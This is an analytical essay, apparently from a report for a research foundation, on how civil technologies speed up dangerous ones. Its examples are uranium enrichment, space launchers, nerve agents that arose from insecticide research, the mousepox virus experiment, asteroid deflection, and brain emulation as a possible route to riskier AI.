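In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium for power stations together. Their company, Urenco, used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, which had him translate German documents about the centrifuges. After India's nuclear test he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help, and at the end of 1975 he went home with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Export rules at the time did little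 to stop those companies from selling components individually.

Pakistan was making weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. So one employee at a European supplier of reactor fuel helped four weapons programmes, although Libya later gave up its programme.

The technology reached Pakistan through a person who changed jobs, one of the channels described earlier. Urenco had not sold Pakistan anything, and the Dutch government had not agreed to share the technology. He mattered because he had worked on the most sensitive step that power and weapons share. If he had spent those three years designing cooling towers, he would have had little to offer. One leak also made the next more likely, since India's test, which relied on a civil reactor, gave him his reason to write home.

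### What the statistical studies count

A few famous cases can't show how often civil programmes lead to weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood, and Fuhrmann concluded that no kind of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

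Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), although they studied a narrower kind of help. According to Miller's summary, countries that receive IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle (producing nuclear fuel and handling it after use) are more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, may therefore also be helping some countries to develop nuclear weapons.

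Miller found that 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction at some time before 2010 and never sought nuclear weapons. The power programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb. In five other countries, including France and South Africa, the weapons programme came first.

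He then compared countries with and without power programmes. Except in the first row, a country counts as having a power programme if it has a reactor running or under construction.

| | No power programme | Power programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, counting only running reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
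| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the country faced American sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The top two rows, which seem to point in opposite directions, both depend on very few events. The 0.17 per cent comes from one country starting a weapons programme in 592 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), and the 0.51 per cent from four in 780. One of the four is Iran, which had stopped building its reactor by the time it began seeking weapons. Without Iran, the higher figure is no longer close to statistical significance.

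Wealth and industry also distort the comparison, since a rich industrial country can afford both reactors and bombs. Before adjustment, a country with a reactor running or under construction has about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme. When Miller adjusts for income and industrial capacity, this falls to 1.4 times and could easily be due to chance. In the same calculation, having a substantial industrial base multiplies the odds by 7.24. In seven of his nine versions of the analysis, power programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of seeking weapons, but none of the nine effects was statistically significant.

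There have been so few weapons programmes that Miller's data can't rule out a modest effect. The success rates also depend heavily on how he classifies North Korea. He treats it as having no power programme, because it kept its reactors secret and had not connected them to power lines. If it is moved to the other group, 2 of 7 weapons programmes succeeded without a power programme and 5 of 10 succeeded with one, though other scholars' lists of weapons programmes show little sign of such a gap. Still, the data make it hard to believe that building power stations has a large effect of its own.

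### Do the findings conflict?

Fuhrmann's and Miller's papers conflict less than their titles suggest. If a government signs a cooperation agreement, sends fifty physicists abroad for training, buys a research reactor, and then drops its plans for a power station, Fuhrmann counts this as civil nuclear help, but Miller doesn't count it as a power programme. More than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power and never began to build a power station.

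Miller deliberately excludes research reactors. He thinks testing whether nuclear knowledge in general is linked to weapons would be close to circular, since nobody can build a bomb without some of that knowledge. But CIRUS, which made the plutonium for India's test, was a research reactor, so his measure of civil activity leaves it out.

Neither measure captures the centrifuge transfer. Khan took the designs without any cooperation agreement, so there was nothing for Fuhrmann to count. Miller correctly lists the Netherlands among the countries with nuclear power that never sought weapons, but its civil programme helped several other countries to seek them. A study of whether each country misuses its own power programme will miss any effect that crosses a border. This is a serious gap for the foundation, which has to worry about the whole world.

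Researchers still disagree about whether nuclear power stations make weapons programmes more likely. Fuhrmann finds that agreements about nuclear power are associated with more weapons programmes, while Miller finds no clear effect from the stations themselves. One possible explanation is that some governments signed agreements because they already wanted the option of a bomb. The correlation would then overstate how much nuclear power contributes to weapons programmes.

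The evidence best fits a strong link at enrichment and reprocessing, a weaker link through training and research reactors, and little or no extra danger from a power station that runs on imported fuel. None of these studies gives a value for *k*, because they compare countries with and without civil programmes and do not measure how fast either path moved.

### How a power station can hold back a bomb

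Miller agrees that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks political obstacles roughly cancel this out, and that they exist largely because governments feared the technical link and acted on that fear. He suggests that the old prediction that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons may have been partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

One obstacle is the attention that reactors attract. They are hard to hide, they involve regular purchases from foreign companies, and inspectors usually come with them. The bottom two rows of the table fit this, since American analysts rarely underestimated a weapons programme that had a power programme beside it, and sanctions were more than three times as common. But the analysts also overestimated these programmes 48 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the others, so they seem to have been more suspicious rather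 than better informed.

The other obstacle is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because of threats to their fuel supply. Both also relied on the United States for their defence, so, as Miller acknowledges, his argument was more likely to hold for them than for most countries.

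In the late 1940s Sweden set up a civil nuclear programme, mainly to generate electricity but partly to prepare for a bomb, since the reactors would also produce plutonium. By the early 1960s this was going badly. The heavy water in the reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the agreement. A reprocessing plant would not have made economic sense for civil purposes until 1975. Swedish officials then concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. The United States sold that uranium on condition of inspections, and kept the price low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. The Swedes had tried to make the civil and military programmes share as much as possible, but as the civil programme improved, it shared less with the military one.

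The strength of the coupling therefore depended partly on the price of fuel, which a government could change. The foundation could try something similar by paying for designs that work well for their intended purpose but are awkward to use for anything else.

Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" the ability of developing countries to build nuclear weapons. His main case is Yugoslavia, which received civil nuclear help from abroad and considered building a bomb but never did. If he is right, the coupling between civil and weapons programs was sometimes negative. One country's history can show that this is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

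Political restraints such as sanctions work only while someone is willing to enforce them. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built bombs while they had power programmes. France chose a type of reactor that could produce both electricity and weapon-grade plutonium, and the United States did not threaten sanctions. South Africa used its power programme to justify an enrichment plant that later made the uranium for its bombs. The United States did impose sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when it needed the two countries for more urgent purposes.

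Analysts watching the civil path also missed another route to a bomb, even though they knew which danger and which country to watch. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq could not get a bomb by the 1990s unless a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor, preferably one for power. Iraq instead worked on enrichment in secret, and may have been only a few years from a bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

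### Conditions on the most dangerous steps

If nuclear power and nuclear weapons are most closely linked at enrichment and reprocessing, suppliers can withhold the technology for those two steps and sell everything else. The United States has done this through "Gold Standard" cooperation agreements, in which the buyer promises not to make nuclear fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes the agreements with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan. It also reports that a senior American official disliked the term because it seemed to belittle all the other agreements.

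Inspections cover what the conditions allow, but they can only detect the diversion of nuclear material, not prevent it. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, warns that even with better detection, nobody can count on the system to respond quickly enough once a country starts diverting material. Governments also disagree about what to do with countries that may have broken the rules. Conditions work only if the supplier has something the buyer can't easily get elsewhere. For this reason, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center on Miller's findings treats the decline of the American nuclear industry as a danger.

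The same disputes continued in 2026. In March, Canada agreed to sell India $1.9 billion of uranium under a ten-year nuclear deal, according to ARY News' *Pakistan shows concern over India-Canada uranium deal* (2026). Pakistan complained that India was again getting special treatment. An opinion piece, Global Security Review's *India and Canada Thaw Frosty Relationship to Push Uranium Deal*, says India could divert the uranium to weapons, as it did with the plutonium from CIRUS.

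India has its own uranium mines, so if imported uranium runs its power stations, it can use more of its own for weapons without breaking any promise about the imports. Inspections of the Canadian fuel would not remove this less obvious risk. Similarly, a foundation that pays for one part of a laboratory's work may free the laboratory to spend its other funds on something else.

*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Center for the National Interest, 2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an agreement in July to support Saudi nuclear power, which Congress still had to review. The United States has moved away from nuclear cooperation with China. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes long-standing American fears that China could use civil reactor technology in warships or civil plants to make bomb material. China has had nuclear weapons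 since 1964, so the fear about warships concerns a different danger from the one most of the rules were written to prevent. None of these deals has yet produced evidence about coupling, because the leaks in the earlier cases took about ten to twenty years to matter.

### Space launchers and missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, and early space programmes relied heavily on converted missiles. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, launched Sputnik in October 1957, less than two months after its first successful long-range test. In 1962 an Atlas missile, modified to carry a capsule, took John Glenn into orbit. Military budgets paid to develop these rockets, which made space exploration cheaper.

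In India, by contrast, the civil space programme helped the missile programme. The space agency built the SLV-3, a small four-stage rocket that first put a satellite into orbit in 1980. The project's director, the engineer A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, had trained with NASA for several months in the 1960s. In 1982 he moved to India's defence laboratories to lead the missile programme. The Agni missile, first tested in 1989, had a bottom stage based on the solid-fuel first stage that had flown on the SLV-3.

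A missile also needs things that a satellite launcher doesn't, such as a warhead that survives re-entry and guidance accurate enough to hit a target on the ground. Japan has launched satellites since 1970, for many years on large solid-fuel rockets, without building a long-range ballistic missile. As with nuclear power, the civil programme made weapons easier to build, but the government still had to decide to build them.

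In 1987 seven Western countries, including the United States, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common export limits that covers space launchers as well as missiles. Such controls can easily restrict the wrong component, as a case from the early 1990s shows. India was buying engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from Russia. The United States imposed sanctions, and Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology. These engines are excellent for lifting heavy satellites but nearly useless for missiles, because crews can't keep them fuelled and ready to fire. India's own version first worked in flight in 2014, after the country had already tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres. The sanctions probably delayed India's hydrogen engines by years and did little to slow its development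 of long-range missiles.

The American officials knew which danger they feared, and they could have asked any rocket engineer which engines suited a missile. A funder who can't identify the danger would be much less likely to choose the right component to restrict.

### Why the remedies needed a known danger

The measures that weakened the coupling between nuclear power and nuclear weapons all started from a list of the materials and equipment needed to make a bomb. Inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium because they know that bombs need them. Suppliers restrict sales of enrichment plants but sell turbines freely for the same reason. Physicists could draw up this list in the 1950s because the United States had already built atomic bombs in 1945 and everybody knew what the danger was.

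Suppose instead that reactors had come first, in a peaceful world where nobody had thought of a nuclear bomb. Eisenhower's programme would then have looked safe. Exporters would have sold reprocessing plants as a way to save fuel, nobody would have kept track of the plutonium, and Urenco's designs might have been in textbooks. When somebody finally thought of the bomb, dozens of countries would already have had the material for one. Even ten years after Hiroshima, Canada agreed to build the CIRUS reactor in India and relied on a promise that it would be used peacefully.

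The foundation is in much the same position with its settlement. One part of its life-support programme may be as harmless as a turbine, while another may contribute to the danger, as a reprocessing plant can contribute to making a bomb. The foundation can record who receives its equipment and put conditions on sales, which may help if somebody recognizes the danger in time. But it can't tell which parts to hold back, and holding back everything would give up most of the speed it was paying for.

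## Shared knowledge: insecticides, pest-control viruses and asteroid deflection

Knowledge is harder to control than equipment. A country can stop supplying fuel for a reactor it regrets selling, but a scientist can't take back a published result. Research can also contribute to a dangerous technology that seems unrelated to it. Chemists trying to protect crops discovered nerve agents, and biologists trying to make mice infertile produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Engineers who learn to push an asteroid away from the Earth also learn something about pushing one towards it.

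### From crop pests to nerve agents

In the 1930s the chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for new insecticides at the German company I.G. Farben. According to Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*, he hoped to help fight world hunger. On 23 December 1936 he made tabun, which was extremely poisonous to people as well as insects. It was the first nerve agent, a type of poison that kills by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles.

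A Nazi decree required inventors to report anything of possible military use, according to Lockwood's history of insects in warfare. Schrader reported tabun, and the army called him to Berlin to demonstrate it on animals. The army was impressed and gave him a new, well-equipped laboratory, where he discovered sarin in 1938. In military tests, sarin was ten times as toxic as tabun. Another chemist, Richard Kuhn, discovered a third agent, soman, in 1944, too late for Germany to produce it in the war.

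BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* states that I.G. Farben, which BASF had helped form, made tabun and sarin at a factory near Breslau. American Scientist's *Nerve Agents* adds that the sarin plant was not yet working when Soviet forces captured it. Germany stockpiled thousands of tonnes of tabun but never used it against the Allies, perhaps partly because Hitler's advisers assumed that the Allies had discovered the same poisons.

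British chemists studied related substances during the war, but the Allies learned of tabun only when they captured German shells in 1945. British and American weapons laboratories had strong reasons to look for such a poison, yet in more than eight years they did not find tabun, which Schrader had found while researching insecticides. This suggests that his research brought the weapon forward by years, though the estimate is rough because a German military chemist might have found tabun a year or two later.

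The Nazis needed no new discovery to kill people with Zyklon B, another I.G. Farben product. It was already on sale as a pesticide when they began using it in gas chambers in 1941. According to BASF, they murdered far more than a million people with it, most of them Jews.

### A pesticide too poisonous to sell

The second family of nerve agents, the V-agents, also came from pesticide research. In the early 1950s Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at a subsidiary of the British company ICI, developed an insecticide. ICI put it on the market in 1954 but withdrew it around 1958 because it was too dangerous for farm workers to handle.

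By then the British military had known about it for years. In 1951 the government had asked chemical companies to report any unusually poisonous substances they found, but had received little of interest. The companies worried about their trade secrets, so officials began giving each substance a code number that hid which firm had sent it. ICI's compound reached Porton Down, the military's chemical research centre, probably in late 1952 or early 1953. The surviving records don't show exactly how much ICI passed on and how much Porton's own chemists worked out.

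Porton's chemists then made more poisonous versions, and by May 1954 Britain had told the United States and Canada. Britain gave up its plans for large-scale production in 1956, but the following year the US Army chose one of these compounds, VX, for its arsenal. (American Scientist identifies the substance ICI first made in 1952 as VX, although government papers suggest that substance was an earlier relative.) In 1968 some VX escaped from an army proving ground in Utah and killed more than 3,000 sheep 27 miles away. When the treaty banning chemical weapons came into force in 1997, the United States declared about 4,000 tonnes of VX and Russia more than 15,000 tonnes of a similar agent. Both have since destroyed their declared stocks.

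ICI and the military tried to keep their work secret, but the Soviet Union and France knew about the V-agents by the late 1950s. This fits von Neumann's estimate that military secrets last about five years.

The nerve agent programme also helped insecticide production. A British plant set up to make nerve agents had spare capacity, and ICI paid it to manufacture the insecticide between 1955 and 1958. Hansard (1994) prints a letter in which the head of Britain's chemical defence establishment explained this to a member of the House of Lords. He denied that the work was part of nerve gas research or that the insecticide had ever had a military code name. Historians of the programme disagree with him about the code name.

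### Why most pesticide research gave the military nothing

The rest of the British search suggests that pesticides and nerve agents are less tightly linked than these two discoveries make them look. In July 1953 officials wrote to 19 firms on one list, and a trade association approached 25. Officials tried again in 1957 and visited several companies. The firms were mostly willing to help but had little to offer. A pesticide company wants something that kills insects and spares people, so its chemists avoid substances likely to poison mammals. One company explained that it stopped work on any exceptionally toxic substance it came across, and so knew very little about such substances.

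Pesticide research therefore usually contributed nothing to chemical weapons, but on two occasions it led to a new class of them. The patent studies suggested an average coupling strength of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 between fields that depend heavily on each other. That average could come from a thousand projects that each contribute a little to another field, or from one that contributes a great deal. The foundation has only one settlement to fund, so the average is a poor guide to what that settlement will contribute.

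The British search also shows that knowledge sometimes spreads because someone goes looking for it. ICI's compound became a weapon because officials were collecting compounds that others had rejected. It was too toxic to people to be a good insecticide, and that toxicity made it useful as a weapon. The foundation might think carefully about who receives its finished air recyclers and still overlook an abandoned experiment that a visitor hears about over lunch.

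The research eventually produced a large civilian benefit, but the armies had their weapon first. According to OUPblog, which published Lockwood's account, companies kept searching and found related chemicals far more toxic to pests than to people. These became some of the most widely used insecticides in the United States.

### A virus for making mice infertile

Plagues of mice regularly destroy grain in Australia. In the late 1990s a team that included Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw tried to develop a virus that would spread among mice and make them infertile. They worked with mousepox, which doesn't affect people. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, including those vaccinated against ordinary mousepox.

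The experiment alarmed people because mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign wiped it out. If somebody brought smallpox back and altered it in a similar way, the vaccine might not work. The experiment did not show that the vaccine would fail, because a result in mice may not carry over to a different virus in people. *Killer virus*, Nowak's January 2001 report for *New Scientist*, nevertheless described the mouse virus as a step away from "the ultimate bioweapon".

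The result surprised the researchers, although their original proposal had mentioned that the altered virus might be lethal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. They thought this unlikely because the mice they had tested before were naturally resistant to mousepox. A committee at CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, and a national committee for genetic work both reviewed the proposal. Jackson recalled that neither raised any concern beyond the usual precautions for keeping a virus inside the laboratory.

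Those precautions would have stopped the virus from escaping, but not the knowledge from spreading. The committees were considering whether the experiment was safe to do, and it probably was, but the harder problem was whether it would be safe for people to learn the result.

### The decision to publish

Before publishing, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two of the world's leading authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. Henderson and Fenner understood what the work meant for defence against biological weapons but saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO also asked the Australian government, which had no objection. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001.

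According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the government's main argument was that another group might try something similar with a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous the result could be. This is a good reason to warn other laboratories, but it is less clear that it required a full scientific paper, because a warning can specify what to avoid without including every detail.

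Jackson also pointed out that four earlier papers had described similar effects in related viruses, and the journal had published comparable work in 1996 and 1998. If so, the new paper was less useful than the headlines suggested, both to a would-be attacker and as a warning to defenders. The failure of vaccination seems to have been new, and it mattered to both.

The government also noted, correctly, that the work had not broken the treaty against biological weapons. But the treaty forbids making such weapons and says little about which results of peaceful research to publish.

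Critics said that the paper showed terrorists how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. This worry grew after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in October 2001. No known attack has used the result, but attacks with contagious viruses are so rare that this is only weak evidence that publication was wise.

The publicity may have done more harm than the paper, since very few people outside the field read the *Journal of Virology*. Scientists and officials had thought carefully about whether to publish. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, the story became famous because Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper in passing while *New Scientist* was interviewing him about something else.

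The Federation of American Scientists reports that security worries completely overshadowed the original aim of developing a mouse contraceptive, and CSIRO ended the project before it produced one. Other researchers pursued the dangerous part of the research. In 2003, an American scientist who had done related experiments to help prepare defences against bioterrorism told the Los Angeles Times that he was receiving hate mail.

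This outcome is worse than any in the simple model of a race, which assumes that money speeds up the chosen path. Here work on the chosen path stopped, while anyone who wanted a more dangerous virus had gained a hint. No value of the coupling strength *k* describes that, because when the speedup *a* is 1, *a*<sup>*k*</sup> is also 1. The foundation could spend thirty years on its settlement, make an alarming discovery, and abandon the work out of caution, having brought the danger closer without building anything that protects people from it.

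### Sagan and Ostro on asteroids

An asteroid about ten kilometres wide hit the Earth 66 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs. By the early 1990s, some scientists and weapons designers wanted to build rockets and nuclear explosives that could push the next one off course. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Sagan and Ostro replied that building them could make people less safe.

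They estimated that an asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres wide would wreck agriculture and probably kill over a billion people. Such impacts happen every few hundred thousand years, so the chance of one in the next century was about one in a few thousand. Elsewhere in the article they put the odds at 5,000 to 1.

But anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged that hitting the Earth is harder than missing it, but not tens or hundreds of times harder. They named an asteroid that would pass close enough in 2070 for someone to redirect it with explosives totalling about 60 megatons, roughly the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. They also thought it unwise to assume that no ruler would ever want to do this, since Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945.

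They did not try to calculate the chance of misuse, but called it "unknown but probably much higher" than the natural risk. Even a perfect defence could remove only the natural risk, which is at most 1 in 5,000 per century. If the defence also created a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse per century, it would expose people to five times the danger it removed. To be worth building, the system would need a chance of misuse below about 1 in 500,000 a year, which seems hard to promise for any powerful technology.

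Skeptic recounts a story that Sagan used to explain the problem to the public. The people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve their health. The marsh had also kept out their enemies, who marched in once it was gone and destroyed the city.

### Survey first, build later

Sagan and Ostro recommended looking for asteroids and putting off building anything to move them. Astronomers had proposed a survey with six telescopes that would find more than 95 per cent of the large ones within thirty years, for about $300 million. If they found one on course for the Earth, people would probably have decades to build a defence, with cheaper and safer technology than they had in 1994, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting. Brooks (1997) also recommended more detection and caution about deflection, and suggested that an international body might have to decide whether and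 how to test it.

This doesn't work for every object. Comets from the outer solar system can arrive with only a few months' warning, and Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger. They accepted that risk because a system able to stop such comets would probably be unaffordable and create dangers less acceptable than the comets.

They pointed out that the survey also has a drawback. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into the Earth. There were probably about 2,000 in total, and with nearly all of them catalogued, an attacker might find a suitable one every few years. But the survey only helps an attacker who can already move asteroids, whereas it helps everyone else immediately, which is a strong reason to do it first.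 The case also shows that two harmless projects can be dangerous in combination, which someone judging each separately would miss.

Through the survey, astronomers have since found most of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, and none of those found is on course to hit Earth. In *The Precipice*, Ord therefore puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid of this size at about 1 in 120,000 in the next century, compared with about 1 in 6,000 in an average century.

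### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for donors, argues that Sagan overstated the danger. Steering an asteroid into one small target takes much better tracking and control than making it miss the Earth, which a push in nearly any direction can do. A defender with technology similar to the attacker's could also push the asteroid away.

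An asteroid would be a poor weapon even for someone who could aim it, and a country with nuclear weapons would gain almost nothing from one. Everyone could see it coming, and a large one would devastate the attacker's own country. Founders Pledge quotes a study by the research organization RAND, which found that smaller asteroids could do as much damage as nuclear weapons, but that using one would take months "at best".

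That leaves people who want to kill everybody, and they have easier ways to try. Founders Pledge gives the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a group with close to that aim. The cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also made small amounts of VX. Both weapons came out of insecticide research.

These are good reasons to think misuse very unlikely in this century. They are weaker over longer periods, because people living on Mars could bombard the Earth without harming their own planet. Deudney takes this possibility seriously. Founders Pledge also concedes that armed forces sometimes build weapons with no sensible use, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

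The replies also don't settle the original comparison. They lower the estimate of misuse, but the survey has lowered the estimate of natural risk too, by a factor of about twenty. A defence against large asteroids must therefore be even less likely to be misused to be worth having. Ord thinks a man-made impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

### What DART changed

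On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, was the first attempt to change an asteroid's path. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

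DART carried no explosives. Sagan and Ostro had concentrated on nuclear weapons, although they said their argument also applied to deflection by collision. If a collision is enough to deflect a small asteroid, governments have less reason to keep nuclear weapons ready for use in space, which removes some of what Sagan and Ostro feared.

The push was also very weak, changing the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. An asteroid a kilometre wide has roughly 240 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by about a hundredth of a millimetre a second. After ten years it would be something like ten kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, and the Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. A spacecraft like that could not be used to aim a large asteroid at the Earth or to deflect one away from it.

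DART also gave some support to the view that aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one. Rubble flying off Dimorphos made the push several times stronger than the spacecraft alone could have. Nobody knew beforehand how large this effect would be, and it probably varies between asteroids. A stronger push than expected is welcome when the goal is to make an asteroid miss the Earth, but it could ruin an attempt to make one hit.

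NASA's DART mission tested a way to move an asteroid without waiting for a threatening one, although Sagan and Ostro had advised waiting. The test still seems reasonable. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids more than 140 metres wide, which could destroy a city or a region, and DART's method suits objects of about that size. Governments that can already destroy cities with nuclear weapons would gain little by misusing the method. The dilemma remains for the far more powerful systems needed to move a large asteroid, which nobody has built.

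### Which of these dangers could anyone have foreseen?

The danger from moving asteroids was the easiest to predict. According to Founders Pledge, the space writer Dandridge Cole described it in a book published in 1964, 58 years before DART. He could predict it without an experiment because the same kind of push can move an asteroid toward Earth or away from it. People therefore had decades to argue about the danger, carry out the survey before the test and choose a weak method for the test.

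Nerve agents were harder to predict. Anyone could have guessed that research on poisons might produce one that killed people, and the German decree shows that the government expected civilian work to yield useful weapons. But neither Schrader nor the army could have known that a search for insecticides would lead to a poison far worse than those of the First World War, which chemical it would be, or when somebody would find it.

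The mouse virus comes closest to an unidentified danger, although the researchers had considered that it might be lethal. They had a sensible reason to think this unlikely, and more careful thought would probably have led them to the same conclusion. They had to do the experiment to find out, and doing it produced the dangerous knowledge.

The foundation can work out how an enemy could use each part of its settlement, as Sagan and Ostro did with asteroid deflection. It might find that a machine for releasing useful microbes into the air could release harmful ones, but it would probably miss a danger like the mouse virus. A settlement that grows its own food needs ways to control pests and to keep microbes alive in sealed tanks, so its biologists could easily come across something just as unexpected.

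The foundation can at least decide in advance who will examine a surprising result, and whom they will tell, before anybody tells a journalist. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended in 2004 that scientists' education cover such problems. But these precautions help only if somebody recognizes the result as dangerous. The Australians noticed the danger because their mice died. If a better gas sensor or a hardier strain of algae supplied what somebody on the dangerous path needed, the foundation's engineers would see only that their equipment was working well.

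## Intermediate products: brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Some people who feared artificial intelligence wanted to speed this research up because they expected a copied human mind to be safer than one programmers built from scratch. Others replied that the research would help AI developers long before anyone could copy a brain. Both sides could name the danger, so they could argue about particular intermediate stages of the research. The foundation can't do this with its settlement because it can't identify the danger.

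In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described how emulation might work. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, the brain's signalling cells, and map them in three dimensions. Engineers would add a model of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. He thought this would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough, since people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

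### Why emulation looked safer

Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. The vast majority believed that emulation would be a safer path to intelligent machines. Salamon suggested that because psychologists already know a lot about people, a project could choose carefully whom to copy. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor later, less human-like AI.

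Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, added that small errors in a copied brain might do little harm, because brains tolerate small disturbances. The world also has billions of human-level minds already, and none has taken it over. An AI built from scratch might be far more capable than any person as soon as it worked.

### What half an emulation could do

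*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) argues that even if emulation were the safest kind of machine intelligence, it wouldn't follow that anyone should promote it. The research might instead produce *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows some of the brain's methods without faithfully copying a brain. Bostrom expected this to be the least safe kind, because people who imitate a mind may succeed without understanding how it works, while people who build one from scratch usually have to understand it. He compared the imitators to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. Emulation also relies on copying, but a good emulation would at least have human motives, which neuromorphic AI would not have by default.

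*Superintelligence 27* points out that capturing a person's values may require a more exact copy of the brain than doing profitable work does. A company could therefore have a product to sell long before it had the safe version. Eth plots safety against likeness to a brain as a J-shaped curve, with AI built from scratch at the left, loose imitations at the bottom and faithful copies at the top right. Researchers working towards a faithful copy have to pass through loose imitations, the least safe stage, on the way.

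Funding brain research to get emulation sooner can backfire, as an example with invented dates shows. Suppose emulation needs fifty years of brain research, and the first thirty-five are enough for neuromorphic AI. Meanwhile, other programmers will build AI from scratch in thirty years, so it will come first if nobody interferes. A funder who doubles the speed of brain research expects emulation in twenty-five years, five years before AI from scratch. But neuromorphic AI now arrives after seventeen and a half years, before either of them. The funder wanted emulation, the best of the three outcomes, but has brought about neuromorphic AI, the worst, in place of AI from scratch, the second best. Doubling the speed again wouldn't help, because neuromorphic AI would still take only 70 per cent as long as emulation.

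Bostrom called this kind of link a *technology coupling*, a term he credited to Carl Shulman. He considered two technologies coupled if developing one has a robust tendency to lead to the other, either as a necessary precursor or as an obvious next step. This is narrower than the coupling that *k* measures, which includes any effect on speed. He warned that it is no use hurrying a good technology if it can only be reached through a very bad one or would immediately lead to one.

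Bostrom thought it was debatable how strongly work on brain emulation would promote brain-inspired AI. AI researchers had borrowed from biology and psychology before, for example when they invented artificial neurons and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Further study of the brain might show them how it stores memories or represents concepts. But emulation needs only good models of small parts of the brain, and these might not reveal how the whole brain thinks. He also noted that if emulation projects took their funds from ordinary neuroscience, neuroscience as a whole might advance no faster.

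### Bostrom's reckoning

Bostrom then supposed that the research did produce a real emulation, and examined three advantages it might have over AI built from scratch.

People might understand a brain emulation's abilities better than an AI's, since they have long experience of human minds. But they have no experience of how a human mind responds when engineers alter it to make it more intelligent. Careful programmers might design an AI whose response to such changes was easier to predict.

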